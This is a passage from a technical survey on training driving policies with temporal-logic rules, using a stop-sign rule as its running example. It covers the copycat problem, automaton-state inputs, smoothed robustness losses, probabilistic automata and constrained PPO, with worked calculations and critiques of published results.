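Imitation can also teach the policy to misuse those images. Drivers mostly continue doing what they were doing a moment ago, and two successive images often reveal what that was, so a policy can score well by copying the driver's previous action. Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020) call this the *copycat problem* in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*.

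They tested for copying on six simulated robots, giving each imitator the current observation and the one before. They then trained a separate network to predict each action from the previous nine. If the imitators were copying, their actions should be easier to predict than the expert's, and they were for all six robots. For a humanoid, the network's mean squared error was 0.693 on the expert's actions and 0.018 on the imitator's. For a two-legged runner called HalfCheetah, it was 0.098 and 0.030. Some of the HalfCheetah imitators never started moving.

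Wen, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Keyframe-Focused Visual Imitation Learning*, explain when training will favour copying the previous action. Suppose copying gives an error of 1 whenever the driver changes action and zero otherwise. Its average error is then the share of frames in which the action changes. In a minute of driving at 20 frames per second, a driver who brakes for one sign and later pulls away changes action in about two frames out of 1,200, so copying has an average error of 0.0017. A policy that responds to the road but is off by 0.05 in every frame has a higher mean squared error, 0.0025, so training favours copying.

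On the road, a policy that copies its previous action can only repeat what it just did, so it drives past the stop sign if it is already moving and never starts again if it is stopped. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't reveal the problem because, as *Resolving Copycat Problems in Visual Imitation Learning via Residual Action Prediction* (2022) points out, training and validation loss are both low.

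Wen and colleagues propose two remedies that keep the past images. In the 2020 paper, they train the policy to discard information about the previous action that doesn't help predict the current one. In the 2021 paper, they give more weight to frames where a network given only past actions makes large errors, such as the moment a light turns green. They report that this made imitation from past images effective in CARLA, where earlier attempts had often done worse than using a single image. Neither remedy gives the policy a signal that a past stop matters, and the stop may still fall outside the window of past images.

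A recurrent network passes a set of numbers from each frame to the next, so its memory isn't limited to a fixed window of frames. It could learn to store whether the car has stopped, as the automaton does, but ordinary imitation trains it only to match the driver, so it could also learn to store the previous action and copy that. An engineer would also find it hard to tell from those numbers whether the network has recorded that the car still needs to stop.

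The automaton state is much less useful to a policy that copies its previous action, because S3 is the same whether the car was braking or accelerating one frame earlier. The policy may still learn from its speed input that a car at rest usually stays at rest, but the rule for pulling away would help correct this.

Recent driving models vary in how much history they receive, from a single image for Toledo and colleagues' 2025 policy to 1.5 seconds of images for AutoVLA. Toledo and colleagues left temporal rules to future work partly because some driving systems handle time internally and don't take a sequence as input. The policy in *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) receives the automaton state directly.

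### Situations missing from the recordings

A policy that receives the automaton state may not use it. Suppose every recorded driver stops about 2 metres before the line, as in the stopping trace. Every frame within 2 metres of the line then has the state S1, and in most of them the driver is accelerating. A network can match these drivers by learning to accelerate near the line regardless of the state. If it later arrives there in S3, it will probably drive on.

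The braking rule can't prevent this by itself, because it adds a penalty only to frames in the training data. A law-abiding driver never reaches the line without having stopped, so recordings of better drivers contain fewer examples of the situation in which the policy most needs the rule.

One solution is to create the missing frames. T4PC created extra frames by changing the car's speed, and the same method could be used to change the automaton state. In frame 5 of the stopping trace, the car is 1 metre from the line, moving at 2 metres per second and accelerating, with the automaton in S1. If the state is changed to S3, the car must instead brake at 2 metres per second squared, and the image can stay the same. This works only for policies that receive a single image, because a longer history would include earlier images of the car at rest, which contradict the new state.

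Toledo and colleagues give a formula for how many frames to add. If n of N frames meet a rule's condition and the engineer wants a share of at least δ, the number is

(δN − n) / (1 − δ), rounded up

The training data for TCP had 206,268 frames. If none of them showed a car near the line in S3, it would take 10,857 new frames to make such cases 5% of the data. Rollouts can also supply these frames, since a partly trained policy will often reach the line without stopping.

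Reinforcement learning uses rollouts from the start, but it can still produce a policy that ignores the rule. Shah and colleagues trained an agent that received the automaton state. It earned rewards for visiting certain small regions and one reward for completing a temporal task, which was to visit three larger regions while avoiding a fourth. The agent earned nothing for the task until it had visited all three. It learned to collect the easy rewards and ignored the task.

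### Wrong states and many rules

A detection error in one frame affects the output of a policy without memory only in that frame, but an error in the automaton state lasts until another transition corrects it. Suppose the car has stopped 2 metres short of the line and is pulling away at 2 metres per second squared when the detector misses the sign for one frame. The automaton moves from S1 to S2, and when the sign reappears it moves to S3, which requires the car to stop again. If this happens 0.25 metres from the line, the car would be travelling at 2.6 metres per second and would have to brake at 14 metres per second squared, which is impossible.

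A missed sign while the car is moving in S3 sends the automaton to S4 permanently. In a monitor this is a false alarm, but a policy that receives the state would have an input for the rest of the drive that was rare in training. The engineer can avoid this by running two copies of the automaton. One stays in S4 to record the violation, and the other supplies the policy's input and returns to S2, ready for the next sign.

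The most dangerous error is a false stop. If the speed sensor briefly reads below 0.1 metres per second during the approach, the automaton moves to S1. The policy may then drive past the line without stopping, and the automaton will accept that drive.

More rules also mean more combinations of states. Brafman and colleagues give each rule its own automaton and track them all in a product automaton. Ten rules with four states each give 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 combinations. They proved that, if each rule's automaton is as small as possible, the product automaton can't be made smaller without losing track of which rules the trace satisfies. The size of a single rule's automaton can also grow doubly exponentially with the length of the formula, though they note that most are manageable.

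The policy's input grows much more slowly than the number of state combinations. Ten automata with four states each need only 40 inputs, one per state, set to 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Many combinations can't occur on a real road, and others require the same action. But the policy still has to act correctly in combinations that don't appear in the recordings, such as when the car still has to stop at the line and an ambulance is approaching from behind.

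Rules about particular vehicles are harder to fit into this scheme because they need a separate automaton for each vehicle. The number of automaton states therefore changes as vehicles come and go, but a simple network needs the same number of inputs in every frame.

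## Making the rule differentiable over a sequence

The braking rule for S3 gives the policy a definite error in every frame, but only because an engineer chose how the car should comply. Each new temporal rule would need another such choice. A more general method would use the formula to compute how badly the car broke the rule over a whole trace, then backpropagate that number into the policy. Toledo calls for this extension of T4PC as future work in the dissertation's final chapter.

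A small change in one speed almost never turns a rejected trace into an accepted one, so the derivative of the automaton's verdict is zero nearly everywhere, and gradient-based training can't use it. Researchers have replaced the verdict with either the robustness of the formula or the probability that the automaton accepts the trace.

### Robustness as nested minima and maxima

Robustness is positive when a formula is true and negative when it is false. *GradSTL* (Chevallier, Smola and colleagues, 2025) defines it for signal temporal logic, first for comparisons between numbers and then for formulas built from them. The table gives these definitions for a trace of n frames, with a row added for LTLf's "next".

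| Formula | Robustness at frame i |
|---|---|
| f > c | f − c |
| ¬φ | minus the robustness of φ |
| φ ∧ ψ | the smaller of the two |
| φ ∨ ψ | the larger of the two |
| X φ | the robustness of φ at frame i + 1 |
| G φ | the smallest value of φ from frame i to n |
| F φ | the largest value of φ from frame i to n |
| φ U ψ | the largest value, over frames j from i to n, of: the smallest of ψ at j and φ at every frame from i to j |

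Unlike De Giacomo and Vardi's until, this version also requires φ to hold in frame j. This closes one of the gaps in the stop formula, because a car that comes to rest in the first frame after the sign no longer counts as having stopped.

Suppose a car passes through a stop sign's 20-metre zone at 6, 4, 2.5, 3 and 5 metres per second, in five frames one second apart. isStopped means a speed below 0.1 metres per second, so its robustness in each frame is 0.1 minus the speed, which gives −5.9, −3.9, −2.4, −2.9 and −4.9. One stopped frame would be enough to obey the rule, so the robustness of the whole trace is the largest of these values, −2.4, which is 0.1 minus the lowest speed.

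Its derivative is −1 with respect to the speed in the third frame and zero with respect to the speeds in the other four, so training on it would slow the car only in the frame where it was already slowest.

The full stop formula gives −2.4 only if hasStop has a large robustness, such as 100 when true and −100 when false. With 1 and −1, the part before the arrow is true by a margin of 1, so its negation is −1. The formula takes the larger of −1 and −2.4, which is −1. Its value then wouldn't depend on speed, and the policy would get no gradient, until the policy's lowest speed fell below 1.1 metres per second.

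### Smoothing the minimum

Log-sum-exp, a smooth stand-in for the minimum, spreads the gradient over several frames:

softmin(v) = −(1/β) · ln Σᵢ exp(−βvᵢ)

The softmin approaches the true minimum as the *sharpness* β grows. Its derivative with respect to each speed vᵢ is a weight, exp(−βvᵢ) divided by the sum of all five such terms.

| Speed (m/s) | Weight with true minimum | Weight at β = 1 | Weight at β = 10 |
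|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.11 | 0.00 |
| 2.5 | 1 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

At sharpness 1, the softmin is 1.84 metres per second and the robustness is −1.74, so the car appears closer to stopping than it was. The error can be large enough to change the sign of the robustness. For n frames at the same speed v, the softmin at sharpness β is v − ln(n)/β. With β = 1, five frames at 1 metre per second give 1 − 1.61 = −0.61, a negative speed, and a robustness of +0.71, so a car that rolled past the sign at walking pace would count as having stopped.

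Sharpness 10 fixes this case by giving a softmin of 0.84 and a robustness of −0.74. But the error grows with the number of frames. At 20 frames per second, a car crossing the 20-metre zone at 0.5 metres per second spends 800 frames there. Its robustness is +0.27 even at sharpness 10. Rejecting that car requires a sharpness of about 17, which puts nearly all the weight back on the slowest frames.

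Averaging the speeds with the same weights avoids false stops, because an average can't be lower than the lowest speed. For the original five speeds at sharpness 1, the average is 2.99 metres per second. But slowing down in a fast frame raises that frame's weight, which can raise the average. The derivatives for the frames at 6 and 5 metres per second are −0.03 and −0.04, so training would push the car to go slightly faster in those frames.

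*Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving* (Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot, 2022) proves that a smoothed LTLf loss is sound, meaning that the loss tends to zero as its smoothing factor γ does if and only if the trace satisfies the formula. The loss uses the same soft maximum and minimum, with zero standing for true and γ corresponding to 1/β. The theorem concerns the limit, so it doesn't rule out mistakes like the false stop at any particular sharpness.

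### From speeds to the policy's outputs

So far the gradient has reached only the speeds. In a recorded trace, the speeds came from the recorded driver, so changing the policy's weights doesn't alter them. The derivative of the robustness with respect to every weight is therefore zero, however badly the driver behaved.

The gradient can reach the policy only through a rollout, in which the policy's own accelerations produce the speeds. The simplest vehicle model is

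vₜ₊₁ = vₜ + Δ · aₜ

where Δ is the time between frames. The speed in frame k is then the starting speed plus Δ times the sum of all accelerations before frame k. Each of those accelerations has the same derivative, Δ, whether the policy chose it one second earlier or thirty.

When Δ = 1, the derivative of the lowest speed with respect to an acceleration is the sum of the weights of all later frames.

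| Frame | Speed (m/s) | Acceleration chosen (m/s²) | Blame with true minimum | Blame at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any frame before the zone | – | – | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 1 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 4 | −1.5 | 1 | 0.87 |
| 3 | 2.5 | +0.5 | 0 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 3 | +2 | 0 | 0.04 |

The gradient penalizes speeding up on an open road half a minute before the car's slowest frame as much as braking too gently just before that frame. Because the policy uses the same weights in every frame, this gradient also trains it to drive more slowly where no sign is in view. The imitation loss would counteract this effect. An engineer could also stop the gradient from propagating back beyond the frame where the sign first becomes visible.

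The blame is equal only if an acceleration doesn't affect the policy's later choices. TCP receives its speed as an input, so it may correct for an earlier acceleration. If a policy lowers its acceleration by 1 metre per second squared when it is going 1 metre per second faster, each frame at 20 frames per second multiplies the blame on earlier accelerations by 0.95. Less than 1% of the blame remains after five seconds. If the policy instead raises its acceleration by that amount, the factor is 1.05 and the blame grows about 130-fold over five seconds.

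The rolling trace from the beginning shows a more serious fault. The car was under the sign in frames 2 to 5, where its speeds were 6, 2, 2 and 2 metres per second. At sharpness 1, the blame is distributed as follows:

| Frame | Acceleration chosen (m/s²) | Blame |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −4 | 0.99 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.66 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 5 | +2 | 0 |

The driver made the violation unavoidable in frame 5, but the gradient with respect to that frame's acceleration is zero. This acceleration changes the speed only from frame 6 onwards, when the car has passed the sign. Braking in frame 5 would have kept the car behind the line for another frame, in which it could have been at rest. The gradient misses this effect because hasStop switches from true to false at the line and provides no derivative for the change, so the list of frames under the sign is treated as fixed. Repeated training steps could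 still produce a stop, possibly well short of the line, by making the car brake harder from frame 2 onwards.

### When the car is at rest, and what the camera sees

The simple vehicle model would let a braking car roll backwards. A realistic one holds the speed at zero:

vₜ₊₁ = max(0, vₜ + Δ · aₜ)

Once this limit applies, braking slightly less still leaves the car at rest, so the derivative is zero. This helps when a drive includes two signs, because the gradient from the penalty for ignoring the second can't pass back through the stop at the first. But if the policy holds the brake forever, a rule that the car must eventually move off would give a loss, yet no gradient from the later speeds would reach the braking outputs. The rule from the last section for pulling away in S1 avoids this problem because its penalty acts directly on the output.

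In a rollout, braking also changes the car's position in the next frame, which changes the camera image and therefore the policy's next output. Backpropagating through this effect requires the derivative of the image with respect to the car's position, which a game engine doesn't normally supply. An engineer can instead treat the images as fixed and pass the gradient through the speeds alone, but the gradient then omits part of each output's effect.

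Backpropagating through a sequence also takes a lot of memory. For ten seconds of driving at 20 frames per second, the network's intermediate values for 200 images have to be stored or recomputed. That one drive would fill most of one of T4PC's 256-image batches.

If a policy outputs waypoints, a loss could score its plan as a short trace without any rollout. AutoVLA's ten waypoints describe five seconds of motion, and the distances between them give speeds that depend directly on the policy's output. But the car follows only the beginning of each plan before the policy makes another, so the policy could keep planning to stop in four seconds until the car was too close to the line to stop.

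### Automata with probabilistic transitions

The other approach keeps the automaton but stores a probability for each state in place of a single current state. Umili, Paludo Licks and Patrizi, in *Enhancing Deep Sequence Generation with Logical Temporal Knowledge*, write these probabilities as a row vector q. Each symbol s that the automaton can read has a matrix Mₛ, with a 1 wherever that symbol leads from one state to another. If eₜ(s) is the probability of symbol s in frame t, the update is

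qₜ = Σₛ eₜ(s) · qₜ₋₁Mₛ

At the end of the trace, the probability of acceptance is the total probability in the accepting states, and the loss is the negative logarithm of that total. Every step is a sum or a product, so backpropagation can pass through it.

Umili and colleagues assume that exactly one symbol is true at each step, but hasStop and isStopped can both be true. The stop rule fits this assumption if each of the four combinations of their values becomes a separate symbol. These symbols match the four columns of the rule's transition table. The matrix for "hasStop, moving" has rows (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1), so S1 and S4 stay unchanged, while S2 and S3 both lead to S3.

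isStopped now needs a probability. One choice is 1/(1 + exp(β(v − 0.1))), which is a half at the threshold and falls as the speed rises. For the five speeds at sharpness 1, starting from S2, the probabilities develop as follows. For simplicity, the last row treats the car as certainly moving once it has passed the sign.

| Speed (m/s) | Probability of being at rest | S1: stop made | S2: no sign | S3: stop owed | S4: rule broken |
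|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.003 | 0.003 | 0 | 0.997 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.020 | 0.023 | 0 | 0.977 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 0.083 | 0.104 | 0 | 0.896 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.052 | 0.151 | 0 | 0.849 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.843 | 0 |
| Past the sign | 0 | 0 | 0.157 | 0 | 0.843 |

The probability of acceptance is 0.157, and the loss is 1.85. Its derivatives with respect to the five speeds are 0.01, 0.11, 0.45, 0.28 and 0.04, close to the weights from log-sum-exp. As with log-sum-exp, there is a danger of accepting a car that never stops. A car that spends five frames at 1 metre per second is given a 29% chance of being at rest in each frame, so the automaton accepts it with a probability of 82%. At sharpness 10, the probability of acceptance falls to 0.06%.

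This approach is attractive mainly because hasStop no longer needs an invented robustness value such as 100. hasStop can also use a perception network's confidence as its probability. Toledo recommends work on specifications that account for this uncertainty, because the monitor currently treats the scene graph as certain.

But the update treats the uncertainty in successive frames as independent. Suppose a network is 95% sure in every frame that a stop sign controls the lane. While the car approaches in S3, each frame moves 5% of the probability remaining there to S4, the state for having passed the sign without stopping. After one second at 20 frames per second, 64% of the probability is in S4, although the car hasn't reached the line. Even if the car then stops perfectly, the loss will be about 1.

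Umili and colleagues had a further problem, because their networks output symbols and not numbers. Choosing the likeliest symbol has no useful derivative. They used the Gumbel-Softmax method, which adds random noise G to the logarithm of each symbol's probability y and then applies

softmax((ln y + G)/τ)

Suppose a policy gives braking, coasting and accelerating probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and the noise values are 0.2, 1.1 and −0.3. At τ = 0.5, the result is 0.40, 0.60 and 0.00, a blend of braking and coasting. At τ = 0.1, it is 0.11, 0.89 and 0.00, nearly a definite choice to coast. A driving model that chooses from a list of actions would need something similar, but a policy that outputs an acceleration value wouldn't.

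They tested the loss on 25 random formulas over three symbols, with 1,000 sequences of 20 symbols for each formula. A recurrent network received the beginning of a sequence and had to complete it. With the logic loss, its completions satisfied the formula more often and were closer to the real ones, while its accuracy on the next symbol stayed the same. Every training sequence already satisfied its formula, so the result suggests that a sequence loss can help even when the recorded driver always obeys the rule. However, the data were synthetic and unrelated to vehicles.

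### Losses tested on drawn paths

The 2022 paper by Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot extends 2020 work by Innes and Ramamoorthy, who trained a network to follow temporal rules. Innes and Ramamoorthy's code implemented "not equal" differently from the definition in their paper and had no loss for "until", the operator at the centre of the stop rule. Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot instead defined the loss and its derivative in Isabelle, a program that checks mathematical proofs, and used Isabelle to generate the training code. This protects against errors in translating the logic into code, but not against choosing the wrong formula.

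In their 2025 paper on LTLf, Chevallier and colleagues rewrote the loss to process many traces at once, which made it at least ten times faster. They trained a small network to copy a demonstrated path of 100 points across a plane, then trained it again with the LTLf loss added. They set the smoothing factor to 0.005, the lowest value that gave stable results.

| Rule for the path | Imitation loss | Logic loss |
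|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0587 | – |
| Stay out of a disk | 0.0681 | 0.0263 |
| Visit two points | 0.0694 | 0.0448 |
| Keep below a height until far enough to the right | 0.0688 | 0.0193 |
| Stay out of a disk, touch a point and keep below a height | 0.0807 | 0.0284 |
| Visit two points in an order that needs a loop | 0.0800 | 0.0486 |

The rule with until has nearly the same form as the stop rule, in that both forbid one thing until another has happened. Obeying it raised the imitation loss by 17%. The logic losses are hard to interpret as measures of success because smoothing alone makes them positive. A path of 100 points that stayed well away from the disk would still have a loss of 0.005 × ln 101, or about 0.023, so most of the 0.0263 may be due to smoothing. In plots of the paths, most satisfied their rules, though some violated them slightly.

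Another experiment in the paper adjusted a path's points directly, with no limit on speed. The path avoided the disk by jumping over it between two points. None of the points was inside, so the loss was zero. A stop-sign rule has the same weakness at low frame rates. At one frame per second, a car travelling at 12 metres per second can cross a 10-metre zone without a single frame inside it, so hasStop would never be true.

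The goal of the other experiment was a path with two loops. One formula specified the order of all four points to visit, and a simpler one specified the order only within each pair. When each point on the path could move freely, training on the simpler formula didn't reliably produce the loops. Chevallier and colleagues suggest that "eventually reach this point" gives a gradient to only one point on the path, as the true minimum does to only the slowest frame. The stricter formula worked but took over 70 times as long per training step. The simpler formula was enough when a network generated the path by setting a few parameters of an equation of motion, where changing one parameter moved the whole path. A vehicle model links the frames of a drive in a similar way, which is a reason to expect training on rollouts to work better than adjusting each speed separately.

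*GradSTL* extends this work to signal temporal logic and to frames at irregular intervals. In its case study, a robot had 50 seconds to fetch medicine from a cabinet, take it to a patient's bed and return to its dock. It had to spend five seconds at both the cabinet and the bed, keep to a speed limit and avoid the furniture. Chevallier and colleagues started with a path of 50 points that ran through obstacles, and after 500 steps of gradient descent the path met the requirements. The optimizer moved the points directly and no policy was involved, so the study did not test whether a policy could do the same in a new room. The only result reported is a plot of one path, with no success rates.

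The smoothed definition in *GradSTL* could understate violations in short training clips. To check whether a frame lies within an operator's time limits, it compares the robustness with a time in seconds. For an "always" that begins with the clip, a violation of −r at time t therefore counts as the larger of −t and −r, except in the last frame. If the approach to the sign begins one second into the clip, the stop rule's robustness of −2.4 becomes −1. That value depends only on the time, so without smoothing no gradient reaches the speeds. Starting the clip at least 2.4 seconds before the approach avoids the problem.

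Chevallier and colleagues name STLCG and its 2025 successor, STLCG++, as the closest existing tools. Both also compute robustness in a form that supports backpropagation, but they assume equally spaced frames. That restriction hardly matters for a policy that runs at a fixed rate.

### LTLf violations in a trained policy

In July 2026, Ansarifard and colleagues used the probabilistic automaton to train policies. Their agents moved around a small grid containing walls, bombs and goals, and learned only from recorded episodes. The total loss was α times the logic loss plus (1 − α) times the ordinary imitation loss.

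Ansarifard and colleagues tested two kinds of policy. A Trajectory Transformer predicts the agent's future positions as well as its actions, so the automaton can take its predictions as input directly. A Decision Transformer outputs only actions, like a driving policy that outputs steering and acceleration, so they trained a second network to predict where each action would lead and passed the gradient back through it. The table gives the results for each rule without the logic loss and with the best α.

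| Policy | Rule | α | Satisfied the rule | Reached a goal | Hit a bomb |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision Transformer | Either | 0 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Decision Transformer | Avoid bombs | 0.4 | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Decision Transformer | Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0.9 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs | 0 | 35.3% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs | 0.8 | 49.9% | 2.7% | 47.0% |
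| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0 | 1.8% | 1.8% | 64.7% |
| Trajectory Transformer | Avoid bombs and reach a goal | 0.1 | 4.7% | 4.7% | 65.0% |

The Decision Transformer's perfect scores come from very few training runs. The paper gives the number as three in one place and refers to "both seeds" in another. In Ansarifard and colleagues' June preprint, the same kind of policy still hit bombs at α = 0.4 and first avoided them at 0.6. The best setting may therefore depend heavily on training details. The Trajectory Transformer improved only slightly, and Ansarifard and colleagues leave explaining the difference to future work.

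When the formula contained only the rule about bombs, half of the Decision Transformer's runs obeyed it without reaching a goal, just as a parked car obeys the stop rule. Adding the goal to the formula solved this on the grid, where the gradient also had to pass through a learned model of movement.

### How far this is from a camera-based policy

Some earlier work with signal temporal logic is closer to driving. Chevallier and colleagues discuss a 2020 paper on predicting trajectories with a layer of logical rules, and a 2023 method that corrects a controller's output so that it is guaranteed to satisfy a formula. Both leave out the "until" operator, and the second handles only rules about reaching or avoiding circular regions. The stop rule can still be expressed without "until" if a program has already identified the frames the sign controls, because the rule then becomes "eventually stopped"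 over those frames, as in the five-speed example. But predicting a trajectory is a different task from choosing an acceleration, and a stop sign's zone isn't a circle to avoid.

Furieri and colleagues used a temporal-logic loss to train a controller that steered two simulated vehicles through waypoints. The task had no camera images, traffic or signs.

Ansarifard and colleagues come closest to Toledo's proposal, because they backpropagate LTLf violations into a policy that chooses actions. Their policy works on a small grid, where a learned model has few positions to predict. A camera-based policy would need either a differentiable model that predicts the next image or a gradient that ignores how each action changes the view. With a learned model, training could also find accelerations that stop the car in the model but not in reality.

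The sequence loss would then have to improve on the hand-written braking rule, which already penalizes frame 5 of the rolling trace without a rollout or a model of the car's movement. The loss would be most useful for rules where nobody can write down the right output for each automaton state. For those, an engineer could also use reinforcement learning, which doesn't require differentiating the rule because it can penalize the policy for violations that the monitor reports.

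## Training from violations without differentiating the rule

Reinforcement learning can use the automaton's output directly, so neither the rule nor the simulator needs to be differentiable. The policy drives in a simulator, the automaton processes the trace, and the policy receives a reward of −1 if the automaton enters S4, the state for a broken rule. Training then makes the choices in penalized drives less likely.

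### The policy gradient

The method needs a policy that chooses partly at random, for example by adding noise to its acceleration. Let π(aₜ | sₜ) be the probability that the policy chooses action aₜ when it receives input sₜ, and let R be the total reward for the drive. The derivative of the average reward with respect to the policy's weights is

∇E[R] = E[R · Σₜ ∇ ln π(aₜ | sₜ)]

The probability of a whole trace is a product of the policy's probabilities and the world's. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, in which the world's terms have zero derivative because they don't depend on the policy's weights.

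Suppose the rolling car has reached frame 5, where it is 1 metre from the line and hasn't stopped. The policy brakes or accelerates with equal probability, and one weight θ sets the log-odds of braking. The derivative of ln π with respect to θ is 0.5 if the policy brakes and −0.5 if it accelerates. Braking earns a reward of 0, so it contributes nothing. Accelerating earns −1, so it contributes −1 × −0.5 = 0.5. The average is 0.25, so the update raises θ and makes braking more likely.

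Half of these drives had no effect on training. Subtracting the average reward, −0.5, from each drive's reward fixes this without changing the average derivative. Braking now counts as +0.5 and accelerating as −0.5, so each contributes 0.25.

The *advantage* of an action applies the same idea to every frame:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the average future reward from situation s, and Q(s, a) is the average if the policy takes action a first. A second network, the *critic*, usually learns to estimate V from rollouts. If the penalty for a violation is −1, V is minus the probability of a violation. The next table uses invented probabilities for the rolling trace.

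| Frame | Choice | Chance of violation before the choice | After it | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Coast | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.1 |
| 4 | Coast | 0.3 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
| 5 | Accelerate | 0.5 | 1.0 | −0.5 |

The choice in frame 5 gets the most blame because it made the violation certain, whereas the smoothed rule in the previous section gave it none. But the critic, like the policy, needs the automaton state as input to distinguish this car from one that has already stopped.

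The policy must also stop occasionally during training, or it has nothing to learn from. Suppose it coasts on average, with independent noise of about 2 metres per second squared in each frame. At 20 frames per second, the noise mostly cancels out, and over two seconds it typically changes the speed by only 0.05 × 2 × √40 = 0.63 metres per second, so a car travelling at 6 metres per second will practically never stop by chance. Every approach then gets a reward of −1, the critic's prediction converges to −1, and the advantages go to zero. An engineer can avoid this by starting from an imitation policy that sometimes stops, or by using a reward that also increases when the car slows down without stopping.

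### A penalty that arrives late

Most reinforcement learning discounts later rewards, multiplying a reward k steps away by γᵏ, where γ is slightly below 1. If a policy chooses to roll through a stop when the car is 80 steps from the line, the penalty for not stopping arrives 80 steps later. At 20 frames per second, that is four seconds, or 32 metres at 8 metres per second. The penalty keeps 45% of its weight (0.99⁸⁰) at γ = 0.99 and 1.7% at γ = 0.95.

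Suppose stopping reduces the policy's progress reward by 0.3. With γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty outweighs this loss four seconds ahead. With γ = 0.95 it doesn't, so the policy gains by keeping its speed for now. But a car travelling at 8 metres per second must start braking at least 4 metres from the line, ten steps before it would cross at constant speed. At that point the penalty still has 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% of its full weight, so the best policy brakes as hard as it can. Heavy discounting therefore encourages late braking, which leads to a violation if the policy misjudges the distance slightly.

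The estimate of the advantage can weaken the signal further. A common estimate adds up the critic's surprises:

Âₜ = δₜ + (γκ)δₜ₊₁ + (γκ)²δₜ₊₂ + …

The surprise δₜ is rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ), where rₜ is the reward at step t. Early in training, the critic doesn't predict violations, so the only surprise comes when the automaton enters S4. With γ = 0.99 and κ = 0.95, a typical value, that surprise has a weight of about 0.7% for a decision made 80 steps earlier. As the critic learns which situations lead to violations, the surprise moves to earlier frames.

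Shah and colleagues use *eventual discounting*, which reduces the weight of a reward only when the automaton visits an accepting state, however much time passes between visits. This helps with a distant goal, but it wouldn't help with the stop rule. S1, S2 and S3 are all accepting, so the automaton visits an accepting state in every frame while the car obeys the rule, and the weight would again fall with every step.

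They also reward progress through the automaton, so an agent that must visit three regions receives some reward for reaching the first. For the stop rule, this would mean rewarding the move from S3, where the car still has to stop, to S1. The policy would get this reward as soon as the car stops, but would also have an incentive to seek out stop signs.

### PPO-LTL

Zhang and colleagues, whose policy receives the automaton state, combine temporal rules with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used form of the policy gradient. PPO limits how far one round of training can change the policy. If ρ is an action's new probability divided by its old one, PPO maximizes the average of

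min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where clip keeps ρ between the two limits. With ε = 0.2, a good action that had a probability of 0.5 brings no further gain once its probability reaches 0.6.

In their method, PPO-LTL, an automaton monitors each rule during the rollout and issues a cost when the policy breaks it. Separate critics estimate the advantage for reward, Âᵣ, and for each rule's cost, Âₖ. The policy trains on

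Âᵣ − Σₖ λₖÂₖ

The multiplier λₖ is the price of breaking rule k. After each round it changes by

λₖ ← max(0, λₖ + α(Jₖ − dₖ))

where Jₖ is the average cost, dₖ is the limit the engineer allows and α is a step size. T4PC's prices can only rise, but these fall when the cost is below its limit.

Suppose that accelerating in frame 5 has a reward advantage of 0.2 and raises the expected cost by 0.5. At λ = 0.3, the combined advantage is 0.2 − 0.15 = 0.05, so training still makes accelerating more likely. If the average cost stays at 0.6, the limit is 0.1 and α is 0.1, λ rises by 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.05 per round. After six rounds, λ is 0.6 and the combined advantage is 0.2 − 0.3 = −0.1, so training makes accelerating less likely.

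Zhang and colleagues also prove a convergence theorem that bounds the average size of the remaining training signals after T updates. Each bound has one part that shrinks like 1/√T and another that doesn't shrink. For the multiplier, the second part grows with the largest possible gap between the cost and its limit. The multiplier's signal can't exceed that gap anyway, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the cost ends up near its limit.

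The first tests of the method used ZonesEnv, where a simulated robot moves among coloured zones under rules such as "avoid blue until green". That rule has nearly the same form as the stop rule. The table gives averages over three training runs with different random seeds.

| Method | Reward | Rate of hitting walls |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 17.95 ± 0.84 | 3.7 ± 2.1% |
| PPO with unsafe actions overridden | 10.14 ± 2.82 | 6.0 ± 2.0% |
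| PPO with a safety shield | 15.92 ± 0.55 | 12.0 ± 2.0% |
| PPO with multipliers but no temporal logic | 23.23 ± 1.51 | 6.0 ± 2.0% |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 17.86 ± 0.73 | 4.3 ± 3.5% |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed | 18.61 ± 0.67 | 4.7 ± 3.1% |

Plain PPO hit walls no more often than PPO-LTL. More importantly, hitting a wall has nothing to do with the order in which the robot visits the zones. The paper gives only one figure for breaking the temporal rules, a cost of 56.98 for the version with multipliers but no temporal logic. It doesn't give this figure for PPO-LTL, so readers can't tell whether the method improved compliance.

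The second test used CARLA, again with three seeds. The last row comes from the paper's tests of versions that penalized only collisions.

| Method | Collision rate | Route completion |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.262 ± 0.115 | 0.013 ± 0.008 |
| PPO-LTL, strict | 0.143 ± 0.110 | 0.077 ± 0.107 |
| PPO-LTL, relaxed | 0.170 ± 0.148 | 0.236 ± 0.037 |
| Collision costs only, loosest version | 0.193 ± 0.081 | 0.269 ± 0.297 |

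The strict version's collision rate is 45% below plain PPO's, but the difference is only about 1.3 standard errors with three seeds. The same table lists 154.3 collisions for the strict version and 8.0 for plain PPO, which is hard to reconcile with a lower rate. The strict version's average cost was 0.25, above its limit of 0.02.

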